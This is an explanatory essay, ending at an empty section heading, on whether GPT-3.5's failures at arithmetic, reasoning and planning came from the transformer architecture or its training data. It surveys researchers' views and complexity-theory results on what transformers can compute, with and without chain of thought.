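# Were GPT-3.5's limits set by the transformer architecture or by its training data?

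## What is the argument, and what could GPT-3.5 not do?

GPT-3.5 is a family of large language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. GPT-3.5 ran ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, and for many people it was the first language model they had used. It wrote passable essays and short programs, but it also got three-digit multiplications wrong and made up facts. People who followed the field disagreed about why. Some blamed the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.5 and most language models since. Others answered that a transformer could in principle do everything GPT-3.5 failed at, so the obstacle was the text OpenAI had trained it on.

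### How the model turned text into more text

OpenAI never published a full specification of GPT-3.5, so discussions of it generally rely on the dimensions OpenAI published for its predecessor, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), 96 layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a program first cuts the text into, and the context window is the most tokens the model can process at once.

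GPT-3 keeps the architecture of GPT-2, except for a sparser pattern of attention in alternate layers, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, reports that the model grew from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and the training text from 40 gigabytes to 570.

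To continue a phrase such as "the capital of France is", the model turns each token into a vector (12,288 numbers in GPT-3) and passes the vectors through its layers in order. Each layer begins with attention, in which every position receives information from itself and the positions before it. Each position has a query vector q, a key k and a value v. To update a position, the network computes exp(q·k / √d) using that position's query and the key of each position it can draw on, where d is the length of the key (128 in GPT-3). It divides each result by the sum of them all to get weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. GPT-3 does this 96 times in parallel in every layer, with different queries and keys each time. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

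After the last layer, the model uses the final position's vector to score every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, a program picks one token (ideally "Paris"), and the computation runs again with that token added to the text. Each run is a single pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the number of sequential steps possible in a pass, and the theoretical case against transformers starts from this limit. The weights are the entries of the matrices used in these operations. Each layer of GPT-3 has about 12 × 12,288² weights, so its 96 layers have about 174 billion, nearly all of the model's total.

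At the start of training the weights are random. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, and the model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over these tokens. In base two, −log p is two bits for a token given a probability of one quarter and one bit for a token given one half. An optimiser then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, so its weights were updated roughly 100,000 times. The model learned grammar and arithmetic, which nobody programmed in, only to the extent that they lowered the loss.

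GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% text from a second web collection, 8% text from each of two book collections, and 3% English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered higher quality, so the model trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI turned a model of this kind into ChatGPT by adding a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model's weights according to people's judgements of its answers.

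### GPT-3.5's recorded weaknesses

The usual baseline is GPT-3.5's test scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, which lists them beside GPT-4's. Models of late 2026 score far higher than GPT-3.5 on all of these tests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers' qualifying exam) | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| AP Calculus BC (school exam, graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
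| GSM-8K (grade-school word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode programming problems, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

OpenAI included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's training data, which inflates GPT-4's score on that row of the table. The exam data are not public, and *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that outsiders can hardly replicate the results and that there is evidence of test questions in the training data. That paper also compared the two models independently on a university algorithms exam. ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40 points with GPT-3.5 and 24 with GPT-4, about the average student's score. The gap is real but much narrower than the table suggests, and the person who graded GPT-4's exam knew that GPT-4 had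 written it.

GPT-3.5's failures are clearest in arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the version then behind ChatGPT, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 55% right, and GPT-4 got 59%. With more digits, accuracy fell to near zero. Partly correct answers tended to have the right first and last digits, which a model can get by shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The middle digits need the full schoolbook procedure, in which every partial product and carry feeds into the next. Dziri and colleagues predicted which shortcuts the models would learn by calculating how much each input digit reveals about each output digit, and found that the models did use them.

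Long reasoning failed in a similar way. The same researchers used logic puzzles in which a list of clues settles who lives in which house and keeps which pet, and each deduction depends on earlier ones. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest puzzles to near zero as the number of houses and attributes grew. Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes fifteen steps in a row with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, whose view the 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports, took it as a reliability problem that larger models would fix. At 99.9% per step, the fifteen steps succeed more than 98% of the time. The two sides disagree about how far the error per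 step can fall, which the formula does not show.

In the standard test of planning, a model must find a sequence of legal moves that rearranges coloured blocks into a given pattern. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reported in mid-2024 that all language models to date did badly at it, and that the score of even the largest dropped to almost nothing when the testers disguised the problem with unfamiliar words. The disguise used English words ungrammatically (one object could "feast" another) or strings of random characters, which would confuse a person too. An update to the essay four months later reports that a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, did much better on both the plain and disguised versions.

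GPT-3.5 had two other weaknesses that OpenAI listed among the limitations GPT-4 still shared with earlier models. It stated invented facts as fluently as true ones, and it scored 19 percentage points below GPT-4 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. It also lost whatever a user told it once the conversation ended or ran past the context window, because its weights stayed fixed after training.

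### The argument, reconstructed

No single author seems to have made the whole case that these failures came from the training data, so the version below combines several authors' arguments.

1. Each ability that GPT-3.5 lacked is a computation, a mapping from the text so far to suitable next tokens.
2. A transformer of feasible size can represent that computation: some setting of its weights carries it out.
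3. Training finds the weights that the data call for.
4. GPT-3.5 did not end up with such weights, so its training corpus did not call for them. The shortage is in the corpus.

This is an argument by elimination. Premise 1 is easy to accept for multiplication, because anyone can write down the steps. It is harder to accept for memory across sessions, because no function of the text in the window can supply a fact that a user mentioned last week if that fact is no longer in the window. Premise 2 is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on what "feasible" means. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the phrase "call for" hides a difficulty. Any finite corpus is compatible with countless settings of the weights, which agree on the text in the corpus and differ elsewhere. For example, a corpus full of correct small multiplications fits the general procedure and a large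 table of memorised answers equally well. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an early essay sceptical of scaled-up GPT models, makes the general point using the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect", named after the film in which several witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

The closest thing to an early statement of the argument is an interview that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave while he was still a research scientist at Google. In O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he stated premises 2 and 3 when he said that the fundamental question is whether a model can solve the problem "for some setting of its parameters". If it cannot, no learning algorithm will help, and if it can, "it's only a matter of getting the data and training it."

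Sutskever supported premise 2 by comparing neural networks with the brain. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in a tenth of a second takes at most about ten sequential steps, and a network of about ten layers should be able to do it too. The comparison is persuasive for recognising a face, but it doesn't apply to long multiplication or planning, the abilities GPT-3.5 lacked, because these take people minutes and usually paper.

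Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) is the fullest defence of premise 3 from the GPT-3 period. It follows a language model through training by its loss per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits, and learning letter frequencies lowers it to about 5. Learning vocabulary and spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 bits sentences begin to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. Branwen attributes the remaining gap between a good model and a person to everything the model still predicts poorly, such as that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, that a dead character stays dead, or that an essay is heading for a conclusion. He argues that memorised shortcuts lower the loss quickly at first, but no table can hold every sum on the internet, so doing the arithmetic eventually becomes the most efficient way to predict the answers.

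Branwen wrote that he had never found the thesis convincing by itself, because many algorithms are universal in theory but useless in practice. He noted that training might require more text than exists, that models might be far too small, or that abstraction might need "an entirely different architecture". GPT-3's results persuaded him that none of these problems had stopped progress so far. But those results support a claim about data, model size and computation together, and the argument about GPT-3.5 needs a claim about data alone.

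### Five places where a limit can sit

Five separate factors shape a trained model, but step 4 treats the corpus as the only remaining explanation. The architecture determines which computations can fit into a single pass, and size and training compute determine how many of those the model can do in practice. The training objective sets how heavily each error is penalised, the optimiser searches for good weights but may not find them, and the data supply the examples.

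GPT-3 itself shows that size was a limit in its own right. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each on 300 billion tokens. The larger ones did better on most tasks, with factual recall in the quiz TriviaQA rising smoothly. So did in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. The corpus can't explain these differences, since it was the same for all eight. (The boundary with architecture blurs a little here, because the largest model also had 96 layers and the smallest 12.)

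The training objective matters because it gives little weight to some errors that are glaring to any reader. In Branwen's example, a model guesses "he" or "she" at random even though the name Janelle has already settled which is right. Getting the pronoun right every time would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Correcting errors of logic late in a long argument would lower it even less. A corpus may therefore contain exactly the right examples while next-token prediction only weakly trains the model to use them.

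*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that the architecture must be able to perform an algorithm and that the optimiser must also find it during training. Its example is an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, who built a small network that could represent the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. After more than a million examples, the network still hadn't learned the exact rules, though adding spare weights helped. The result shows that premise 2 can hold while premise 3 fails, but it isn't direct evidence about transformers, because the network was convolutional, an older design for images.

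The effect of data is also hard to isolate. Dziri and colleagues tried the remedy that the argument recommends and trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written-out working instead of bare answers, and when they continued training long past the point where accuracy levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the bare answers alone. Someone who blames the data can reply that the training set lacked larger problems, while a sceptic will say that a model that had learned to multiply wouldn't need them. The choice between these views depends on whether failure to generalise from small problems to large ones counts against the training data or the model.

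More than one change may also fix the same weakness. More layers might have improved GPT-3.5's multiplication, and so might worked examples in the corpus or an objective that rewards correct final answers. If one of these changes works, that doesn't prove its absence caused the weakness. The informative comparisons change one of the five factors and hold the other four fixed.

People in this debate often confuse two senses of the word "data". In the narrow sense, it means the training corpus, the text that a model learns to predict. The broad sense also includes people's ratings of answers, the verdicts of a program that checks solutions, and training examples that a model generates itself. The argument about GPT-3.5 was originally about data in the narrow sense. If the broad sense is stretched to include anything that changes the weights, step 4 is true of every model, so it explains nothing.

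### Who has blamed what

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay that Edge published some years before GPT-3, makes the historical case for data. It covers six well-known advances between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov and IBM's win at *Jeopardy!*. On average, the key algorithm was about eighteen years old at the time and the key dataset less than three. These figures are suggestive, but the sample is small and hand-picked, and the essay treats heavily modified versions of an old algorithm as the same algorithm. GPT-3 doesn't fit the pattern, because the transformer was only three years old in 2020.

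James Betker, then working at OpenAI, made the boldest version of the argument in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After training many generative models, he wrote that nearly every model given the same dataset, enough weights and enough training time "converges to the same point", and that behaviour is therefore determined by "your dataset, nothing else". This was an insider's impression, without measurements, and his named examples are image generators of different designs that produce the same pictures. Because his claim assumes enough weights and training time, model size and compute still matter. Models that agree on material like their training data may also differ on longer or more unusual inputs, where GPT-3.5 did worst.

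Jack Morris's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* ties each of four breakthroughs to a new source of data. Deep networks for images came with ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and transformers came with the text of the web. Training on human feedback added people's ratings, and reasoning models added verifiers such as calculators and compilers. Morris suspects that without the transformer, some other design would have learned from the web. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival architecture, a state-space model, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. But the fact that this took a year of work could also be evidence that architecture matters. Ratings and verifiers are also data only in a broad sense, and both arrived with a new training objective.

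Leandro von Werra's essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* comes closest to explaining GPT-3.5's mix of strengths and weaknesses. Early models were good at what the web has in abundance, such as recipes and news summaries, and poor at mathematics and code, because the raw corpora of the time contained few good examples. Models improved quickly at code once developers drew on public repositories, which gain over a billion commits (recorded changes) a year. For mathematics, the Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. Von Werra acknowledges that larger models explain some of the gain. He also argues that no external dataset can teach a model to admit ignorance, because the right moment to do so depends on what that particular model has retained. On his account, a better corpus would therefore not have been enough to stop GPT-3.5 from inventing facts.

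On the other side, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* two years before GPT-3, "to temper some irrational exuberance" and to ask what else the field might need. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* observes that critics, often including Marcus, have repeatedly said language models could not do some task shortly before the next version did it. That record counts against the individual predictions, but we can learn less from it about what caused the failures, since each new version changed several of the five things at once.

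Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has always believed that most learning has to come from raw data. He compared unsupervised learning to a cake, supervised learning to the frosting and reinforcement learning to the cherry, an image Branwen borrows. He disagrees about the training objective and the architecture. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a system that predicts abstract representations of what will happen next, rather than words or pixels, and uses those predictions to plan.

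François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because enough training data can produce high skill at almost any single task. According to *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, he held in 2024 that language models only appear to reason, by matching new problems to the vast number they have seen. Newer models have since done well on puzzles that models could not solve in 2024, but his definition does not depend on any one score. Von Werra sees "no notable signs of generalization" in language models and infers that developers should collect the missing data. Chollet starts from much the same observation but infers that something is wrong with a learner that needs that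 data.

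## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

Premise 2 of the argument is that some setting of a transformer's weights would carry out each computation that GPT-3.5 failed at. The premise is hardest to defend when the model must answer in a single pass, without writing out any working. Some theorems seem to confirm it for almost any task, while others seem to refute it for logic and planning. Arithmetic with GPT-3's published dimensions, which again stand in for GPT-3.5's, shows that neither group of theorems settles much.

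### Universal approximation

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) gives the most favorable result. It proves that for any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, defined on a bounded set of inputs, some transformer matches the function to within any chosen error, however small, averaged over the inputs. Only the number of layers has to grow, and each layer can be tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four feed-forward units.

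Yun and colleagues' proof builds the network in three stages. Feed-forward layers first round the input to a point on a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each token a number that is unique to that token in that exact sequence, so "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob". More feed-forward layers turn each of these numbers into the required output. The result is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every point on the grid. For n tokens of d numbers each, the network needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. Even with a very coarse grid (δ = ½) and one number per token, that is about 10,000 layers for ten tokens and about 10³² for a hundred, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Yun and colleagues also showed that this exponential growth is unavoidable if the function is assumed only to be continuous.

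So the theorem supports premise 2 only if we drop the word "feasible". It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also gives no reason to prefer transformers to other designs. Plain networks with a single, very wide hidden layer have had a similar guarantee for decades, and Yun and colleagues expect the theorem to hold with any other component that can tell contexts apart in place of attention. Some researchers have also proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they can run any program, but those proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision.

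### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

The case against premise 2 starts from the fact that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single pass. Within a layer, the model updates all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds work to each layer but doesn't allow a longer chain of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by translating transformers into circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that takes in bits and outputs bits. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. AND, OR and majority vote are special cases. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for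 inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that families of threshold circuits can solve when the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n and the depth stays the same for all n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that circuits suit transformers better than older models of computation do, because circuits and transformers both work in a fixed number of parallel stages.

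The proof assumes that every number inside the transformer has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c. This is realistic. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens makes log₂ n equal to 11, and models of this kind use 16 or 32 bits. So few bits can take only about nᶜ different values, and a circuit can afford a separate gate for each of them. One layer then becomes a circuit in five steps:

1. For every pair of positions, the circuit computes an attention score from the two vectors. The inputs are short, so a circuit of depth 3 can list every case.
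2. It adds up the scores at each position. Threshold gates can add n short numbers, to the precision needed, in some fixed depth s.
3. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the value at that position, in depth 3.
4. It adds up the n products, in depth s.
5. It applies the feed-forward network to each position, in depth 3.

That makes 9 + 2s per layer. A model with L layers needs depth 3 + L(9 + 2s), where the extra 3 is for reading in the tokens. For GPT-3 the total is 867 + 192s. The input length n doesn't appear in the formula, so every problem that such a transformer solves in a single pass lies in TC⁰. (A model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back falls outside the theorem.)

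The result doesn't depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what is practical. If the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows, transformers can do even less. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proof that decoder models like GPT-3 can then recognise only the patterns that a machine could recognise without ever returning to a state it had left. Two flips return a light switch to its original state, so no single transformer of this kind can work out whether the light is on for lists of flips of every length.

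That example also shows why such theorems shouldn't be read too literally. A 2020 proof showed that no transformer of a certain restricted kind can tell odd counts from even ones at every input length. But Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) point out in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that other researchers have since built transformers that do this reliably at every practical length.

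The TC⁰ bound rules out harder tasks only if certain conjectures are true. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a transformer should be unable to solve in a single pass, including systems of linear equations, the satisfiability of logical formulas, and planning. This holds for linear equations if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary programs can solve in a reasonable time, and for satisfiability if TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Complexity theorists widely believe both conjectures, but nobody has proved either. Even if both are true, they rule out only exact solutions for inputs that are "large enough", and the theorem doesn't give a size.

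Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel computation made it practical to train GPT-3 on so much text. If they are right, an architecture could avoid these limits only by being less parallel, which would make it slower to train.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row. The prompt lists a series of swaps, such as exchanging the cups in places 1 and 2, and the model must immediately give the final order. A person would go through the list one swap at a time, remembering only which of the 120 possible orders the cups are currently in. A transformer could do the same with one swap per layer, but GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it could track at most 96 swaps this way.

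*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a much faster method, which uses the fact that two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. We can write each rearrangement as the order it produces from ABCDE. Swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, so the single rearrangement BCADE has the same effect as both swaps. Take a list of eight swaps: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5. The method combines neighbouring pairs, then combines the results in the same way until one rearrangement is left.

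| Round | Rearrangements after the round |
|---|---|
| 1 | BCADE (swaps 1–2), ABDEC (3–4), CEADB (5–6), DBEAC (7–8) |
| 2 | BCDEA (swaps 1–4), DEBCA (5–8) |
| 3 | EACDB (all eight) |

Combining two rearrangements means using the second to reorder the result of the first. In the last round, DEBCA puts the fourth cup first, followed by the fifth, second, third and first. Applying this to BCDEA gives EACDB, the same order that the eight swaps produce one at a time.

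All the combinations within a round can happen in parallel, so each round takes a fixed number of layers. Eight swaps need three rounds, sixteen need four, and a million need twenty. In general, n swaps need about log₂ n rounds. This number grows very slowly, but a given transformer has a fixed number of layers, so for every transformer some lists are too long for this method.

Some tasks can be done without adding layers as the list grows. With the light switch, the order of the flips doesn't matter, so one attention layer can count them all at once and the feed-forward network can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues showed that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for a wide range of tasks, including the same puzzle with three or four cups. The algebra behind these shortcuts fails at five cups, for the same reason that equations of the fifth degree have no general formula. A 1986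 theorem by David Barrington implies that a fixed-depth solution for five cups would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ. The best known method for five cups needs more layers for longer lists, but no one has proved that a better method is impossible.

### How much depth is enough

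The method as Liu and colleagues constructed it needs a different set of weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed that requirement with a transformer that repeats the same block of layers about log₂ n times. They also worked out how far an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers can get. With d layers, it can track the cups through a list of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 rearrangements. This comes to 54 for a model with 32 layers and about 220,000 for one with 80. (The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as high, which don't follow from the formula.)

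For GPT-3's 96 layers, the formula gives about 3.5 million swaps. At six tokens per swap, the model's window holds only about 340. Even if the construction doesn't suit the alternate layers, which use sparser attention, the other 48 would still cover about 860 swaps. The construction uses an idealised form of attention, and a real model would also need some layers to read the English. But the theorem that looked like a barrier still leaves a wide margin at this length, so Premise 2 very probably holds for the five cups.

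Merrill and Sabharwal also trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five items. For each model size, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Adding about five layers doubled that length. In models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. These results closely match the theory, but the models were trained only on this task, which would have been rare in the web text used to train GPT-3.5.

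The same paper also addresses connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network has a path from one point to another. Long chains of inference (A implies B, B implies C, and so on) have this form. Each round doubles the length of the paths the model can detect, so log₂ n rounds are again enough. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) links this to a conjecture in parallel computing theory that no method can solve the problem in substantially fewer rounds.

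If the number of layers were the only limit, a 96-layer model could handle a network of 2³⁸ points, or about 275 billion. But for a network of n points, the construction also adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt, so a 2,048-token window has room for only 12 points. It also needs some attention heads that can look ahead in the text, and GPT-3 has none. Less demanding constructions may exist, but this one doesn't show that GPT-3 could trace paths through a large network in a single pass.

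The results are more favourable for nested questions, where the model has to answer smaller questions before the main one. An example is which US state's highest mountain has the lowest elevation. In *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025) proved that no fixed number of layers can handle unlimited nesting, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. But the number of layers needed is only one less than the number of levels in the question, because a transformer can solve everything on the same level at once. Few questions that people ask have more than five or six levels. However, the proof assumes that the model receives the question's structure along with the input, while GPT-3.5 had to work that out from the wording.

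### Combining two facts

Peng and colleagues chose a task much closer to ordinary use. The prompt lists the mothers of n people and then the professions of n mothers, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. To answer, the model must look up one fact and use the result to look up another. They proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector that each head puts out, and p is the number of bits in each number.

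The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the name in the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know which mother matters, so she has to send her entire list. There are nⁿ possible lists, so it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them apart. Attention gives her fewer bits than this. Each head passes on only a weighted sum, which is d numbers long, and one total. At p bits per number, that is (d + 1)p bits per head. If her message is too short, two different lists will produce the same message, and for some question Xavier will get the wrong answer.

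For one layer of GPT-3 at 16 bits, the left side of the formula is 96 × (128 + 1) × 16 = 198,144. The right side, n log₂ n, is larger only when n is above roughly 14,350, or about 26,900 at 32 bits. For the bound to apply, then, the prompt would have to list the mothers of more than 14,000 people. Even if each fact took a single token, a 2,048-token window would hold only about 1,000 mothers and 1,000 professions, and n log₂ n would be about 10,000. When the bound does apply, it guarantees an error rate of only about 10% with 20,000 people, and never more than a third with any number.

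The bound also covers only one layer. Peng told Quanta Magazine that the proof was not easy to extend (*Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*). *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) later took a different route and gave the first proof for several layers that doesn't rely on any conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each using the result of the one before. A transformer with L layers fails at it whenever Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt, but even a small model can do it with L + 1 layers.

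This is a considerable mathematical advance because it shows that a single extra layer can make an enormous difference, but it is an extremely weak limit on real models. For a transformer with just two layers of GPT-3's width, at 16 bits, it applies only to prompts of more than 10^1355 tokens, and every further layer raises that threshold enormously. The two results show that any given transformer will fail at some lookup task. Quanta Magazine took them as evidence of a "hard limit" that may call for other architectures, but they don't show that GPT-3.5 was ever given such a task.

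### What this means for GPT-3.5's weaknesses

Peng and colleagues believe that complexity theory explains much of the failure that Dziri and colleagues recorded. They argue that multiplying long numbers is a case of circuit evaluation, which means computing the output of any circuit from its description, and that transformers probably can't solve this problem in general. But a problem that is hard in general can have easy cases, and multiplication is one of them. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites a proof that threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply numbers of any length, so the TC⁰ bound doesn't exclude multiplication. The bound hardly matters for three-digit numbers anyway, because there are only 810,000 pairs and GPT-3 has over 200,000 weights for each, so GPT-3.5's score of 55% must have some other cause.

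Logic puzzles are a better candidate. In their general form they are satisfiability problems, which a transformer can't solve in a single pass if TC⁰ is smaller than NP, and their deductions depend on one another, which uses up layers. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the puzzles with four houses and four attributes, according to Quanta Magazine. Yet a puzzle of that size has only 24⁴ = 331,776 possible arrangements, and the theorems don't apply to any particular size. Peng and colleagues reply that such difficulties often begin at moderate sizes, though they admit that people routinely solve very large cases of some problems that are hard in theory. Nobody seems to have shown whether a 96-layer transformer can solve these puzzles in a single pass. Premise 2 is more open to doubt here than for any of GPT-3.5's other weaknesses.

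The blocks test fits Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem poorly, even though planning is also on their list of excluded problems. The model writes its plan one move at a time, so it has many passes to find it. Having too few layers should also have hurt performance on the plain and disguised versions about equally, since the underlying problem is the same, but the models did much worse on the disguised one.

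These theorems mostly don't explain invented facts, although Peng and colleagues began by looking for the cause of them. Their theorem is about combining facts that are already in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 made up an obscure person's birthday, it failed at a single lookup in its weights, which doesn't take many steps. Peng and colleagues also suggest a cause that fits better, that a language model has to produce some token even when none is likely. The theorems don't cover forgetting earlier conversations at all, since they are all about computing an answer from the input.

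## Does writing out intermediate steps remove that limit?

The limits in the last section apply when a transformer has to answer at once. GPT-3.5 could instead write out its working, known as a chain of thought, and read it back before answering. In theory this removes the limit on sequential steps as long as the model can keep writing, but each written token requires another pass through the network and takes up room in the context window.

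### Why written steps add depth

The output of GPT-3's 96th and final layer can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. All 96 layers can use that token in the next pass, so a hundred written tokens allow up to 9,600 layers of computation in sequence. But each token carries little information. GPT-3 picks it from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it holds less than 16 bits, while each vector inside the network has 12,288 numbers.

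In 2022 a team at Google showed that prompting models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them (Quanta Magazine, *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*). The extra tokens alone might have helped, regardless of their content. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using four open models that write long chains before they answer. They let each model finish its chain, replaced the chain with meaningless filler, and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at in parallel but adds no sequential steps, because the same filler could have been in the prompt from the start.

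### How a transformer can imitate any computer

A Turing machine is a simplified computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head positioned over one cell, and an internal state from a short list. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and which way the head moves. Turing machines can do any calculation a modern computer can, though slowly.

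Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can imitate any such machine by writing one token per step. Each token records only what changed. For example, a machine that adds one to the binary number 1011 (eleven) starts at the right-hand end in a state called "carry". When it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left, and when it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops.

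| Token | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 0 | left |
| 2 | carry | 0 | left |
| 3 | done | 1 | none |

The tape now holds 1100, or twelve, but the model never writes the tape out while it is calculating. It reconstructs the part it needs. To produce the third token, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the current state, "carry", from the second token.
2. It adds up the moves so far. Two moves to the left put the head over the second cell.
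3. It looks for the latest token that wrote to that cell. There isn't one, so it takes the symbol from the original input, which is 0.
4. Its feed-forward network looks up the rule for "carry" and 0, which gives the third token.

The second step is hard because attention computes averages and can't add directly. A head position of 6 comes out as 6/20 at the 20th token and as 6/50 at the 50th, so the model can't match the two values to the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the model also compute 1/20 and 1/50. The pairs (6/20, 1/20) and (6/50, 1/50) point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network rescales them to the same length, as transformers routinely do with their vectors. Any other head position gives a different direction.

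The number of layers stays the same however long the calculation runs. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they read a program from the tape and run it. A single setting of the weights could therefore run any program put in the prompt. The proof idealises the transformer a little. Each attention head averages over only its highest-scoring positions, and the normalisation is slightly more flexible than usual.

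### How many steps a task needs

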